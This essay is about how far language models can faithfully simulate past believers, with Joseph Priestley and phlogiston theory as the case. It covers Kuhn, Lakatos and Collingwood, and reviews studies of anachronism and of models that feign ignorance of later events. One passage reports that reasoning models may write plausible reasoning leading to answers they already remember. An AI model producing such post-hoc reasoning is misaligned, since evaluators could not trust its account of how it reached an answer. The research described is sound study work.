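When a historian writes that phlogiston leaves a burning candle, she restates a belief without asserting it. Kuhn explained this with an idea from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who suggested in 1982 that new styles of scientific reasoning bring new candidates for truth or falsehood. According to Kuhn, people judge a scientific statement in two steps. They first ask whether it is a candidate at all, which depends on their lexicon, and if it is, they ask whether the evidence supports it. Priestley's original statement was a candidate for the chemists who shared his vocabulary. The historian's restatement, made to readers who don't share it, is no more a candidate than a metaphor is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* reports that Kuhn also held the reverse, that new statements are nonsense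 in the older vocabulary.

Kuhn did not intend this to protect phlogiston from the evidence, and he thought that scientists have good reasons for replacing one lexicon with another. But he did hold that a lexicon is neither true nor false, only better or worse suited to some purpose, and many people will find that too generous. Feyerabend remarked that we use the concept of a unicorn when we deny that unicorns exist. Similarly, someone who has learned the word "phlogiston" can presumably say, in her own voice, that there isn't any. Kuhn's view is more persuasive for sentences that assume phlogiston exists and say something further about it.

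Whether old beliefs can be stated in modern terms matters for measuring what a model treats as true, because the measurement usually begins with statements that researchers have labelled true or false. Truth probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, depend on such labels. Labelling "phlogiston leaves the burning candle" false assumes a translation. If "phlogiston" means "some of the material in the candle", the sentence is true, since the carbon and hydrogen in the wax leave as carbon dioxide and water vapour. If it means "a material whose escape is what burning consists of", the sentence is false. If Kuhn is right, neither paraphrase is what Priestley said, and chemists today have nothing to label. Anyone who labels the sentence false should also label "phlogiston does not leave the burning candle" true, but that sounds as if the phlogiston stays in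 the candle.

If a model once trained to play Priestley agrees with the sentence containing "phlogiston" in a neutral context, it may have changed its view of what happens when things burn, or it may have slipped into Priestley's vocabulary while still expecting what a modern chemist expects to happen to the candle, the jar and the air. Both are failures to keep the persona separate, but only the first is clearly adoption, and we can't tell which occurred from the model's agreement alone.

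### Sorting six sentences

A partial remedy is to sort statements by how far they depend on the old vocabulary. A *shared observation* reports something Priestley and a modern chemist could both check, in words they apply to the same cases. A *translatable claim* goes beyond observation, but modern words express it closely enough for both to know what they disagree about. A *bound claim* needs a term from the untranslatable group. One can sort a sentence by trying to rewrite it without those terms, then asking whether Priestley would have accepted the result as his meaning. The table does this for Priestley as of late 1775.

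| Sentence | Priestley | Chemist today | Sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| A candle burns more fiercely in the air from mercury calx than in common air. | Accepts | True | Shared observation |
| A mouse dies sooner in the air from mercury calx than in common air. | Rejects | False | Shared observation |
| Iron gives up some of its own material when it rusts. | Accepts | False | Translatable claim |
| Lead smelted from its calx contains something that came from the charcoal. | Accepts | False | Translatable claim |
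| Phlogiston leaves the burning candle. | Accepts | Depends on the translation | Bound claim |
| The atmosphere consists of nitrous acid and earth. | Accepts | Depends on the translation | Bound claim |

The sentence about the candle in mercury-calx air uses the old words "air" and "calx", but "what the red powder gives off when heated" could replace them without changing the observation. The table follows Kuhn in assuming that rival theories can share observations, which Feyerabend might have denied. Priestley's experiments provide many shared observations, which fits Chang's point that phlogiston had detailed links with observed phenomena and practical operations.

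The reworded sentence about rust tests a belief very close to Priestley's, but not exactly the one he held. "Iron gives something up" would be too loose, because rusting iron gives off heat and a modern chemist would have to agree with that. "Some of its own material" excludes heat, but it commits Priestley to the view that phlogiston is a material, and he had left room for doubt about that. The reworded sentence is also close to the bound claim about the candle, which makes Davidson's point a problem here. Whoever sorts the statements has to decide how much change of wording to tolerate, and sensible people may disagree.

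The sentence about the atmosphere is easy to misclassify. It contains no unfamiliar words, so a search for "phlogiston" would miss it, and most readers would immediately mark it false. But chemists used "earth" to mean a class of substances, not soil, and what Priestley called nitrous acid was closer to modern nitric acid. A reader who takes the words in their modern senses is judging a different statement. As Kuhn warned, strong evidence for one of two identically worded statements need not be evidence for the other.

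The sorting also changes with the date. By 1783 Priestley had identified phlogiston with inflammable air, now called hydrogen, after he heated lead calx in it and found that the gas disappeared and the calx turned back into lead. A persona set in that year could say that lead calx takes up phlogiston and becomes lead. If "phlogiston" means the gas in the vessel, a modern chemist would agree that it turns the calx into lead, but would add that the hydrogen ends up in water, not in the metal.

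## Rational reconstruction and re-enactment: which believer is to be simulated

A simulator that has learned Priestley's vocabulary perfectly may still draw conclusions from his theory that he did not draw himself. Priestley believed that natural processes clean spoiled air by removing phlogiston, so his theory left room for air even cleaner than the atmosphere. Looking back in 1775 on the discovery of dephlogisticated air, he wrote that he might naturally have imagined an air with less phlogiston than the atmosphere, but he "had no idea that such a composition was possible". Suppose a user asks a persona set in July 1774 whether any air could be better than common air. A careful phlogiston theorist might say yes, but the real Priestley would probably have said no.

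Whether an answer is faithful depends on whom the simulation is meant to match. Philosophers of history had a similar disagreement earlier. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos wanted to show how far the growth of science had been reasonable, while the philosopher R. G. Collingwood wanted historians to rethink the thoughts of particular people.

### Lakatos and the improved past

In *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions* (1971), Lakatos describes a *rational reconstruction* as an explanation of why it was reasonable for scientists to accept or reject a theory. To write one, a historian needs a view about what is reasonable in science, which Lakatos called a methodology. Whatever the historian can explain as reasonable using that methodology belongs to *internal history*. Everything else is *external history*, which Lakatos left to psychologists and sociologists.

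The same event can fall on either side of this line, depending on the methodology. Schindler's *Beyond footnotes* goes through several of Lakatos's examples. Inductivists, as Lakatos caricatured them, think scientists should accept only what they have proved from the facts. They can explain why Kepler concluded from Tycho Brahe's precise observations that planets move in ellipses, but not why scientists collect some facts and ignore others. Karl Popper held that scientists should reject a theory that fails a test. By that standard, the astronomers who kept Newton's mechanics when it couldn't account for Mercury's orbit were dogmatists. Lakatos thought they were reasonable, because he judged a whole *research programme*, a series of theories with a common core. He held that scientists may protect the core from awkward results as long as the programme keeps predicting new facts.

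A Lakatosian could probably count Priestley's defence of phlogiston in 1783 as internal history, since the theory had just led him to a striking new result. His defence of it in 1800 is harder to count as internal, and the historian might explain it by his age and isolation instead. Bloor's symmetry requirement forbids explaining the two defences in these different ways.

Lakatos became notorious for his advice about facts that don't fit a rational reconstruction. He wrote that internal history may sometimes be a "radically improved version" of what happened, and that one way to handle the discrepancies is to tell the improved story in the text and put the real one in footnotes. He did this himself with the chemist William Prout, who thought that all atomic weights were whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. In Lakatos's text, Prout knows that the measured weight of chlorine is 35.5 and keeps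 his theory anyway. Lakatos admits in a footnote that the real Prout thought it was 36.

Kuhn replied that this was "not history at all but philosophy fabricating examples". Part of his objection was that Lakatos wanted to use history to test methodologies, but a history already tidied to fit a methodology can't test it.

Lakatos later called the footnote remark an unsuccessful joke and said he had never written history that way. He had done so at least once, in the Prout case, though Schindler considers the distortion minor. Lakatos also had a better defence, which Dimitrakos explains in *Kuhn's Philosophy of History of Science and the Defense of Scientific Rationality*. Lakatos thought historians couldn't recognise past science as science without some standard of rationality. He thought the best standard was the one that made most sense of the actual record, so that as standards improve,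 internal history would "reclaim ground from external history". This gives philosophers a reason to get the facts right, but Kuhn still wanted historians to establish what happened before anyone decided which parts of it were rational.

Kuhn's complaint is more serious for a simulation than for a book. Lakatos's readers can check the footnote about Prout, but someone chatting with a Priestley whose reasoning has been improved has nothing to compare him with. A model may also improve Priestley's reasoning without being asked, since developers train assistants to give coherent, well-reasoned answers.

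### Collingwood and the incapsulated thought

In *The Idea of History*, Collingwood describes a historian reading a Roman emperor's edict. To understand it, she has to do more than translate it. She has to see the situation as the emperor saw it, work out what else he could have done, and find his reasons for choosing as he did. Collingwood called this re-enacting the emperor's thought, and he meant this literally. He thought that a reader who properly follows one of Plato's arguments goes through Plato's own process of argument, not a copy of it.

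Collingwood argued that a historian who re-enacts Thomas Becket's thoughts does not become Becket, because he knows he is his present self re-enacting them. Similarly, to know Plato's philosophy without forgetting his own, he must both re-think Plato's and think "other things in the light of which I can judge it".

In *An Autobiography* (1939), Collingwood explained what keeps a revived thought separate from the historian's own, with the example of Admiral Nelson at Trafalgar. Nelson's decorations made him an easy target, but he refused to remove them, saying that he had won them in honour and would die with them in honour. To understand this, Collingwood imagined himself on the deck under fire, asked himself whether to change his coat, and gave Nelson's answer. No question in Collingwood's own life called for that answer. He called the revived thought "incapsulated" among present thoughts,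 which contradict it and so hold it on a separate plane, where it can't spill over into the historian's real life.

This is an early account of simulation without adoption. The historian takes on Nelson's question and reasons and reaches his conclusion, but doesn't act on it. On this account, too, the historian's present knowledge makes the exercise safe, so a simulator that suspended its own view would remove the safeguard. Psychologists and philosophers who study how people understand other minds later called a similar separation quarantine.

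Göttlich and colleagues cite Collingwood as a forerunner of their period-only models, but his account of re-enactment doesn't fit them well. According to *TimeCapsule* (2026), which describes a model trained on nineteenth-century text, such a model cannot have any knowledge of the aeroplane, so its ignorance isn't a pretence. It therefore has no present thoughts to contradict the old ones. Collingwood insisted that a person who thinks what someone once thought is a historian only if he knows that he is doing it. So if anyone is re-enacting the past when a period-only model answers a question, it must be the user.

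Collingwood's contemporary Michael Oakeshott doubted re-enactment, holding that historians only arrange their own present experience as if it were past. Collingwood partly agreed about the danger, noting that politicians writing their memoirs often credit their younger selves with ideas they had later. He thought only documentary evidence could correct this. He also conceded that sensations and feelings, such as the shock of a discovery, can't be re-enacted. On this view, a simulated Priestley can report that the mouse's survival astonished him but can't recreate the astonishment.

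Collingwood's account of what prevents adoption is also open to doubt. His "plane" is only a metaphor, and it doesn't explain why re-enacting a belief shouldn't lead to adopting it. In a later book, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robin George Collingwood*, he pointed out that scientists often argue usefully from suppositions they know to be false, and that their arguments are no less valid for it. That seems right, and it covers working out what follows from phlogiston, but it doesn't show that a person could do this every day for a year without her beliefs changing.

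Mistakes are also hard to re-enact. A historian can re-enact a good argument by making it herself, but to re-enact a bad one she would have to find it convincing. She will be tempted to repair it, which would produce an improved version of the past, as Lakatos's reconstructions do.

### A person, a reasoner or an archive

A simulation could represent the actual Joseph Priestley or an idealised reasoner who holds the phlogiston theory and accepts whatever follows from it. A language model could also represent the texts that happen to survive from the period.

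Asking whether people have an immaterial soul would distinguish them. Priestley, a Christian minister, would have said no. According to *Priestley by Ellen Sharples (1794)* (2019), a short online biography, his science was integral to his theology, and he tried to combine belief in God with materialism and determinism. The idealised reasoner would have no answer, because phlogiston theory doesn't supply one. A model that reflected English books of the 1770s as a whole would probably say yes.

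Faithful simulation means matching the actual believer at a chosen date. The idealised reasoner is still useful for questions the historical record doesn't cover, since any guess about how Priestley would have answered them has to start from what his theory implied. Nanay (2010), in *Rational Reconstruction Reconsidered*, uses Lakatos's framework to argue that historians need both the history of scientific thought and the history of the scientists.

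A language model may not be able to simulate a person at all. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that historical models represent the structure of surviving archives, not past minds or populations. What survives depends on who could write, which genres they wrote in and what later generations kept. Its "validity ladder" separates textual, discursive and population-level claims. In Priestley's case, a textual claim might be that phlogiston and charcoal often appear together in books of the 1770s. A discursive claim might be that chemists who wrote about calcination treated it as a loss of phlogiston. A population-level claim might be that most English people believed this, but chemistry books are poor evidence for it because most English people never wrote about calcination.

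*Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, a historian's essay from April 2026, reports that Talkie-1930, a model trained on text published up to 1930, gave a median answer of around 1860 when asked 100 times what year it was. Asked 70 times about its age, job and home, it overwhelmingly described a man, surprisingly often a Londoner, with jobs such as physician, journalist or "gentleman". Its developers had used etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides to teach it to converse, and the essay suggests that this made it sound more like someone in a late Victorian parlour. The essay calls "Chat with Abraham Lincoln" a ruse, because a model has no special access to anyone's inner life. It recommends using vintage models to explore the "mental furniture" of a period, such as the authorities people cited and the associations they made without thinking.

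Two other papers from 2026 are similarly cautious. *Time Machine Experiments* warns against treating a period model as a person sampled from a past population. *Chronologic*, a test of how well models represent the past, asks for a type of writer, such as "an Indian historian in the 1920s", rather than a named individual. That is a sensible compromise for people who left few texts.

Priestley left thousands of pages, many of them about his own mistakes, and historians have little else to go on either. The archive argument rules out the claim that a model contains Priestley's mind. But a faithful simulation only needs to give the answers he would have given, and it is an open question how often a model of texts can do that for someone who wrote so much.

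### Four grades of faithfulness

Some of the right answers are much easier to produce than others. At the lowest grade of faithfulness, the persona uses words like "calx" and "inflammable air" and sounds like an educated Englishman of the time. At the next, it states the opinions Priestley wrote down, with as much confidence as he had in them. A model can do this by recalling his books or a modern summary of them.

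The third grade is inference to new cases. The persona has to say what Priestley would have expected from an experiment he had not yet tried, which requires using his concepts and not just repeating his conclusions. The fourth is response to contrary evidence. When a result contradicts Priestley's views, the persona has to abandon or defend the same claims he would have, and propose the experiment he would have tried next.

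The fourth grade is the hardest because a theory rarely determines what its believers should do when results conflict with it. For example, nobody could work out from the definition of phlogiston what Priestley did in the experiments he described in his 1783 paper. He heated water in clay retorts and collected so much air that he thought he was turning water into air. When he switched to a glass retort, he got almost nothing but steam, which left him "utterly disconcerted". He wondered whether the water needed phlogiston from the fire, so he tried adding oil and iron filings. When that failed, he went back to clay and tested one objection after another. Air was in fact getting in through the porous clay, a possibility he had dismissed as contrary to the laws of hydrostatics.

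A tester can check the two higher grades by setting the persona at a date just before an experiment, describing the results one at a time, and comparing its answers with what Priestley went on to write. (The tester would also have to make sure that the model isn't simply remembering the paper.)

### Lead calx in inflammable air

The experiment that restored Priestley's belief in phlogiston, described in the same 1783 paper, suits this test well. He put minium, a red calx of lead, on a piece of broken crucible inside a large vessel of inflammable air (hydrogen) standing over water, and heated it with a twelve-inch burning lens.

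The tester first asks the persona what will happen. Phlogiston theory predicts that the calx will turn to lead if the gas can supply phlogiston. But Priestley was half persuaded by Lavoisier at the time and had "no fixed opinion". He thought that if phlogiston existed, inflammable air probably consisted of phlogiston and something else, so some other kind of air should be left over. His friend Richard Kirwan had always held that inflammable air simply was phlogiston. A persona that confidently predicts that all the gas will disappear therefore simulates Kirwan more accurately than Priestley.

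The minium turned black and then ran as liquid lead, while the water rose inside the vessel. The persona should infer from this that the calx is absorbing something from the gas. Chemists agreed that phlogiston turns a calx into a metal, so it should then conclude that the gas must contain phlogiston. If the persona says that the gas is removing something from the calx, it is using modern chemistry.

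Priestley stopped when about 45 ounce measures of inflammable air had shrunk to five, and he couldn't distinguish what remained from the gas he had started with. He repeated the experiment with minium he had treated to drive out any air, and reduced 101 measures to two. Nothing else had separated out, so he concluded that inflammable air was nothing but phlogiston. Given these results, a persona should abandon the prediction it made at the start.

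Some of Priestley's results fit his theory less well. Using calx that had stood in the open for some weeks, he reduced 150 measures of air to ten, and the remainder was phlogisticated air (mostly nitrogen), which looked like the leftover ingredient he had originally expected. He heated some of the same calx by itself, found that it gave off phlogisticated air, and attributed the remainder to the calx. He also got no lead from minium in nitrous air, though he thought nitrous air held as much phlogiston as inflammable air did. He suggested that nitrous air held its phlogiston "too obstinately" to give it up to minium, but admitted that it gave it up readily to common air. Priestley took neither result as a refutation, so a persona that did would be reasoning more like a Popperian than like him.

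The tester should also ask about weight. If lead is calx plus phlogiston, it should weigh more than the calx it came from. Priestley often tried to show this and couldn't, because the heat drove off some of the calx as fumes. He said he would not doubt the gain in weight if someone could prevent that loss.

On Lavoisier's theory, Priestley had missed two things, the first of which was water. A calx contains dephlogisticated air, which combines with the inflammable air to make water as the metal forms. In November 1783 Lavoisier reported burning the two airs together over mercury and collecting water that weighed about as much as they had. Priestley's vessel stood over water, and his minium was already damp. By modern figures, the gas that disappeared in his 101-measure trial would have made a little over two grams of water, or about half a teaspoonful. According to Le Moyne College, water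 is so common that chemists could easily overlook its formation.

Lavoisier also argued that a calx loses weight when it becomes a metal. In the same trial, the calx would have lost about two grams of oxygen, while the hydrogen that Priestley thought it had absorbed weighed only about a quarter of a gram. But Priestley could attribute any loss to the fumes.

A persona set in April 1783, when Priestley sent in his paper, shouldn't mention the water unprompted. If the user brings it up, the persona needn't give up phlogiston. On 26 April, five days after the date on Priestley's covering letter, his friend James Watt proposed that water consists of dephlogisticated air and phlogiston without their latent heat (reprinted by Revolutionary Players). On that view, water in the vessel would mean that the calx had contained some dephlogisticated air, but the phlogiston theory could still be true.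 Lavoisier thought this sort of flexibility was just what was wrong with the theory. In a paper he began reading in Paris two days after the Royal Society heard Priestley's, he complained that phlogiston's defenders described it in incompatible ways and were inconsistent about its weight. A persona that answered as Watt did would be a believable phlogistonist of 1783, but it might not be a faithful simulation of Priestley, who in 1796 was disputing that water could be decomposed at all.

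## How modern knowledge enters a simulated past

A model playing the Priestley of April 1783 has probably read that water formed in his vessel, but it must answer as if it had not. To keep such later knowledge out, researchers have told a modern model what date to assume, fine-tuned it on old text, or trained a new model on nothing written after that date. Nearly all their tests use prose and events from after 1800, and few involve a discarded theory, so the results bear only indirectly on phlogiston.

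### Writing like someone in 1910

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, first tested style by having models continue passages from books from 1905 to 1914. The models included GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914. GPT-4o's prompt included the book's date, a long excerpt and an instruction to continue in the same style.

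The researchers trained a separate program to guess when a passage was published, then used it to date the continuations and some real passages from the same decade. They compared the two sets of guesses using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. GPT-1914 scored 0.006. GPT-4o scored 0.310 because the program placed most of its prose near the present. Giving GPT-4o twenty sample passages instead of one made the result slightly worse, at 0.350. But when the researchers fine-tuned a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, on about two thousand passages from the right decade, its divergence from real prose fell to 0.002.

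Measured by a program trained to date prose, the fine-tuned modern model did at least as well as the model trained on no modern text. But this measure is coarse, because the program could assign the right date to a passage containing ideas that nobody had in 1910.

The researchers therefore turned to human readers. They chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. In one, from 1913, the writer imagined rich colours at sunrise on the moon, since nobody had yet seen photographs of a world without an atmosphere. Others dealt with Alsace, which was then part of Germany, and with beri-beri, which people often blamed on a fungus rather than a poor diet. The researchers wrote a question for each passage, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on some of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

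Three experts first read 120 answers each and judged whether a writer in 1914 could plausibly have given them. They accepted 80% of the fine-tuned model's answers, 64% of GPT-4o's and 48% of the ordinary GPT-4o-mini's. They agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.554, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They found the work hard, partly because they often had to look up what people knew in 1914 and settle questions of degree that a doctorate in the period doesn't answer, such as how ethnocentric a writer of the time should sound. They didn't rate any genuine passages from 1914, which might have scored no higher than 80%, so we can't tell how good that score is.

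A second test avoided these problems by having new experts compare four unlabelled answers to the same question, one genuine and three from models, and pick the one they thought was genuine. They chose the genuine answer 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's 30%, GPT-4o's 10% and GPT-4o-mini's 4%. If they had been unable to tell the fine-tuned model's answers from genuine ones, they would have picked the two equally often.

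Underwood and colleagues found that up to a fifth of the prompted answers, depending on the model, contained disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that". Even a non-expert could spot this mistake. Like the apologetic Priestley, the simulated speaker excuses his ignorance of later discoveries he couldn't know about.

### Newer models and the problem of pastiche

Prompting has become much better, at least for style, since 2025, when convincing simulation seemed as if it might require a model that had read only old text. Underwood and a larger team built *Chronologic* from 187 texts of 1831 to 1930, avoiding famous authors whose words a model might have memorised. Each of its 866 questions comes with a date and some context, such as the writer's nationality or profession. The table shows how some of the models, including the period-only talkie-1930, did when they wrote their answers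 freely.

| Model | Date fidelity | Fit to the context | Sounds human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19.6 | 26.0 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 65.8 | 44.0 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on period text | 98.9 | 53.8 | 88.4 |
| GPT-6-Astra, prompted | 99.3 | 71.4 | 23.7 |
| talkie-1930, tuned for conversation | 87.7 | 32.9 | 32.1 |

Higher is better in every column. Date fidelity compares the apparent dates of a model's answers with those of real passages from the same years, and 100 means no detectable difference. The middle column covers questions that ask for a short passage or a line of dialogue, and genuine answers average 90 on its scale. Claude models judged these answers and agreed with human readers 69% of the time on a sample of pairs, about as often as the readers agreed with each other (67%), so small differences between models mean little.

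GPT-4o's answers sounded 79 years too modern on average, and GPT-6-Astra's only four. But the newest models exaggerate whatever in old prose differs most from present-day norms, so that characters in nineteenth-century novels say "thee" and "thou" when they shouldn't, and women become improbably pious. This is also anachronism, because it presents a modern idea of what the past was like. The real Priestley often just described what happened to the mouse, but a Priestley written this way might mention phlogiston or Providence in every sentence.

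Small phrases can also reveal later knowledge. Asked for the view of a US Army engineer in 1861 on whether rifled guns would replace smooth-bore ones, GPT-4o gave a reasonable answer about the strengths of each, but ended by predicting that both would stay in use "until rifled technology matures further". An engineer in 1861 could have known every fact in the answer, but the final phrase implies that rifled guns will replace smooth-bore ones. The answer scored 0.16 out of 1. Similarly, a medical textbook of 1888 calls the stroke of the heart's ventricle the "real cause" of blood flow, while a modern model calls the heart's contraction the "primary driver". Both phrases use words that existed in 1888, but only the model's leaves room for other causes.

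Fine-tuning still produces the most human-sounding prose. Training on 340 examples made GPT-4.1 better at writing passages, but its score for supplying missing words and sentences fell from 65.6 to 38.9. Imitating Priestley's voice perfectly would not be worth a weaker grasp of the argument.

### Pretending not to know

A model can write in the style of 1910 and still draw on knowledge of what happened in 1914. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told three models to act as if their knowledge stopped at an earlier date and tested them with three kinds of question. Some asked directly about facts that had changed, such as who was the US president in 2022. Others asked what a word, such as "TikTok", meant before it acquired a new sense. The hardest did not mention the later event, even though it affected the answer. For example, a model told that its knowledge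 stopped in 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics would take place in 2020, because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay the Games until 2021.

The instruction succeeded for 82.5% of the direct facts, 70.0% of the word meanings and only 19.2% of the causally linked questions. The models could withhold a fact when asked about it directly, but they usually failed to work out what else would be different without it. A persona with the same weakness might deny knowing of oxygen and then predict that heating lead calx in inflammable air will produce water.

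These tests have a known right answer for a model that lacks the later knowledge. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead compared pretended ignorance with real ignorance. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The answers to 201 of these became known before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and the answers to the other 276 became known after the latest. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models would have forecast both sets about equally well.

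The researchers measured the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting a yes as 1 and a no as 0. Lower scores are better. Without the instruction, the models did far better on questions whose answers had probably been in their training data than on the others. With the instruction, that advantage shrank by 48%.

The later questions don't seem to have been much harder, since human forecasters scored almost the same on both sets (0.232 on the earlier one and 0.243 on the later one). Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions settled in the last quarter of 2024, after GPT-5.1's training data ended but before DeepSeek-V3.2's did. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, though the two did about equally well on questions settled after both models' training data ended.

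When models were told to ignore everything after a given date, their forecasts were still more accurate than they should have been. An audit found no reference to later events in about 98% of their written reasoning. In one exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash forecast with certainty that a new country would join NATO in 2023, and cited ratifications it was supposed to ignore.

How much leaked depended on the subject. The instruction removed 91% of the advantage on business questions but only 33% on geopolitical ones, perhaps because newspapers and websites repeat the results of elections and wars so often. If so, hindsight should be hardest to keep out of a simulation of Priestley when it covers his most famous experiments, because the discovery of oxygen is one of the most retold episodes in the history of chemistry.

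The same method could show whether a simulated Priestley has knowledge that the real one lacked. Suppose a tester sets the persona just before the mouse experiment of March 1775 and asks how likely the mouse is to live for half an hour, twice as long as Priestley expected. A high estimate would probably reflect hindsight, even if the persona explained it entirely in terms of phlogiston. A single correct guess could be luck, but a persona that regularly predicted Priestley's results better than he did would not be a faithful simulation.

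Later knowledge can also affect a model that hasn't been asked to play a role. *Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026) had six models estimate past temperatures from old Central European documents, and found that their estimates tended to be too warm. The effect was small and accounted for only a modest share of the models' errors. A historian who uses a model just to read sources may therefore get interpretations slightly skewed by modern knowledge.

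### Does reasoning help?

Some newer models, called reasoning models, have learned to work through a problem at length before answering. Gao and colleagues found that this helped a great deal on the causally linked questions. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 48% to 72% of them, depending on the model and prompt, compared with 12% to 20% for two ordinary models. Li and colleagues, however, found that reasoning models did worse in their test. After the instruction, the gap between feigned and real ignorance was 0.086 for reasoning models and 0.064 for the others. When the researchers also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the gaps were 0.097 and 0.067.

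The two studies tested mostly different models, but both included DeepSeek-R1, so the choice of models is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A better explanation is that they defined success differently. In the Olympics question, the model chooses between 2020 and 2021, and it passes if the instruction makes it switch to the earlier year. It can use its knowledge that the pandemic caused the delay to infer that someone in 2018 would have expected the usual four-year interval. Similarly, someone who knows about her own surprise party can use that knowledge to act surprised.

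A model has much less to guide it when it simulates a forecast. Knowing that a ceasefire never happened doesn't settle whether a well-informed person a year earlier would have put the chance at 10% or 40%. It is more likely to make some of the arguments look better than they did at the time. Historians have the same trouble with Priestley. They can easily remember that he had not heard of oxygen in 1774, but it is much harder to judge how likely he should have thought it was that the red calx would give off a breathable gas.

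Li and colleagues offer another explanation. Developers reward reasoning models for both correct answers and following instructions, so the models may learn to write an acceptable line of reasoning that ends at an answer they already remember. That could be right, but the study can't confirm it because it didn't vary the training. The reasoning models may also have remembered more about the events, which would give them more to suppress.

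In a third study, *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt for ordinary models. On the causally linked questions, this cut GPT-4o's success from 50.5% to 25.1%, perhaps because thinking aloud brought up the events it was supposed to leave out. But it helped another model, Llama 3.3, when the question was only whether a named battle or war had happened by a given date, which the model could answer by recalling a year and comparing it with the cutoff. Reasoning therefore seems to help when a model can check its answer against a date, and to be less reliable when the later knowledge is implicit in the argument. GPT-4o's drop doesn't quite fit the good results for o3 and DeepSeek-R1 on causal questions, though telling an older model to think aloud is not the same as training a model to reason.

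Asai and colleagues had more success with a pair of short reminders. Before answering, the model restates its cutoff in one sentence, then recalls relevant facts from before that date, with their years, in another. With both reminders, GPT-4o gave the right answer for the period on 66.4% of the causal questions, up from 50.5%. On a set of 900 historical events, with cutoffs up to nine years before each one, Llama 3.3's average rose from 72.0% to 89.5%. The reminders seem to help a model keep track of which period it is speaking from, as Kuhn's bilingual historian must.

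These percentages vary too much between studies to measure a fixed ability. With the same instruction and scoring method, GPT-4o succeeded on 14.4% of the causal questions in the study by Gao and colleagues and on 56.7% in the one by Asai and colleagues. The later study kept only questions that all its models could answer correctly without a cutoff, which probably explains part of the difference. Neither the 19.2% nor the 66.4% is enough on its own to establish how well prompting can produce this kind of ignorance.

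### Models that never read the future

A model can't reveal knowledge that was absent from its training data. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (Fittschen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained from scratch on historical text kept periods apart better than modern models fine-tuned on it. The largest public model of this kind seems to be talkie-1930. It has 13 billion parameters (weights) and was trained on 260 billion tokens (pieces of words) of English text from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026). Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger model, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3, in the summer of 2026, but in September *Chronologic* was still testing the 13-billion-parameter version. Other projects are smaller. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes new models trained on Polish text from before 1918,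 reports that the Zurich group's Ranke-4B models have 4 billion parameters and cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

Levine and colleagues also built a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but trained it on text from the web. The twin did better on standard tests. About half of its lead disappeared when the researchers removed questions that made no sense from the viewpoint of 1930, and the two models were similar at understanding language and handling numbers. Some of the remaining difference probably comes from transcription errors, because software has to read the old texts from scanned pages. With the same amount of computation, a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions achieved 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to about 70%.

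*Chronologic* also compared the twins by checking whether each model gave the genuine passage a higher probability than several wrong ones. On questions with a missing phrase or sentence, talkie-1930 did so 39.5% of the time and its twin 18.2%. Talkie-1930 scored highest of all the models tested this way, but far below the best modern models when it had to write its own answer. A historian estimating how likely a remark was in 1910 might therefore reasonably prefer talkie-1930, though someone who wants a conversation probably would not.

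The text used to train talkie was supposed to stop at the end of 1930, but when asked who was US president in 1936, the model named Franklin Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. It could also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can enter through misdated modern documents, or through introductions and footnotes that later editors added to old books. The more accurate modern transcription systems also sometimes insert modern facts into the text.

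Levine and colleagues introduced more modern influence when they taught the model to hold a conversation. After the etiquette manuals, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers and trained talkie towards the ones Claude preferred. Over this training, Claude's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. They finished with conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, an earlier and smaller version answered in numbered lists, like a web article. The training had introduced a modern standard for a good answer, even if it added no modern facts. That could matter for a simulation of Priestley, who liked to tell his readers about his wrong guesses in the order he made them. Training with a judge that prefers clear, well-organised help might remove that habit.

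TypewriterLM avoids some of this. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. When the researchers taught it to answer questions, every sample answer had to come from an old document and use only words from the source passage and a short list of function words such as "the". A Claude model wrote the first thousand questions to fit these answers, so some influence from modern AI remains.

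Luo and colleagues then asked several period-only models about 1,744 historical events. Talkie-1930 could describe and correctly date 34.5% of those before its cutoff, and TypewriterLM at best 6.2%. No model could do this for more than 0.1% of the events after its cutoff, or for more than 0.9% when the date was ignored. These low rates don't show that little leaked in, because a model that can recall only a third of what it was meant to learn will also fail to recall much of what leaked. One leak came from library records that date a journal by its first issue. A series that began before 1913 could therefore bring in a much later volume, which is how information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 got into TypewriterLM. The researchers add that later social values may have leaked too, which is much harder to test than a date.

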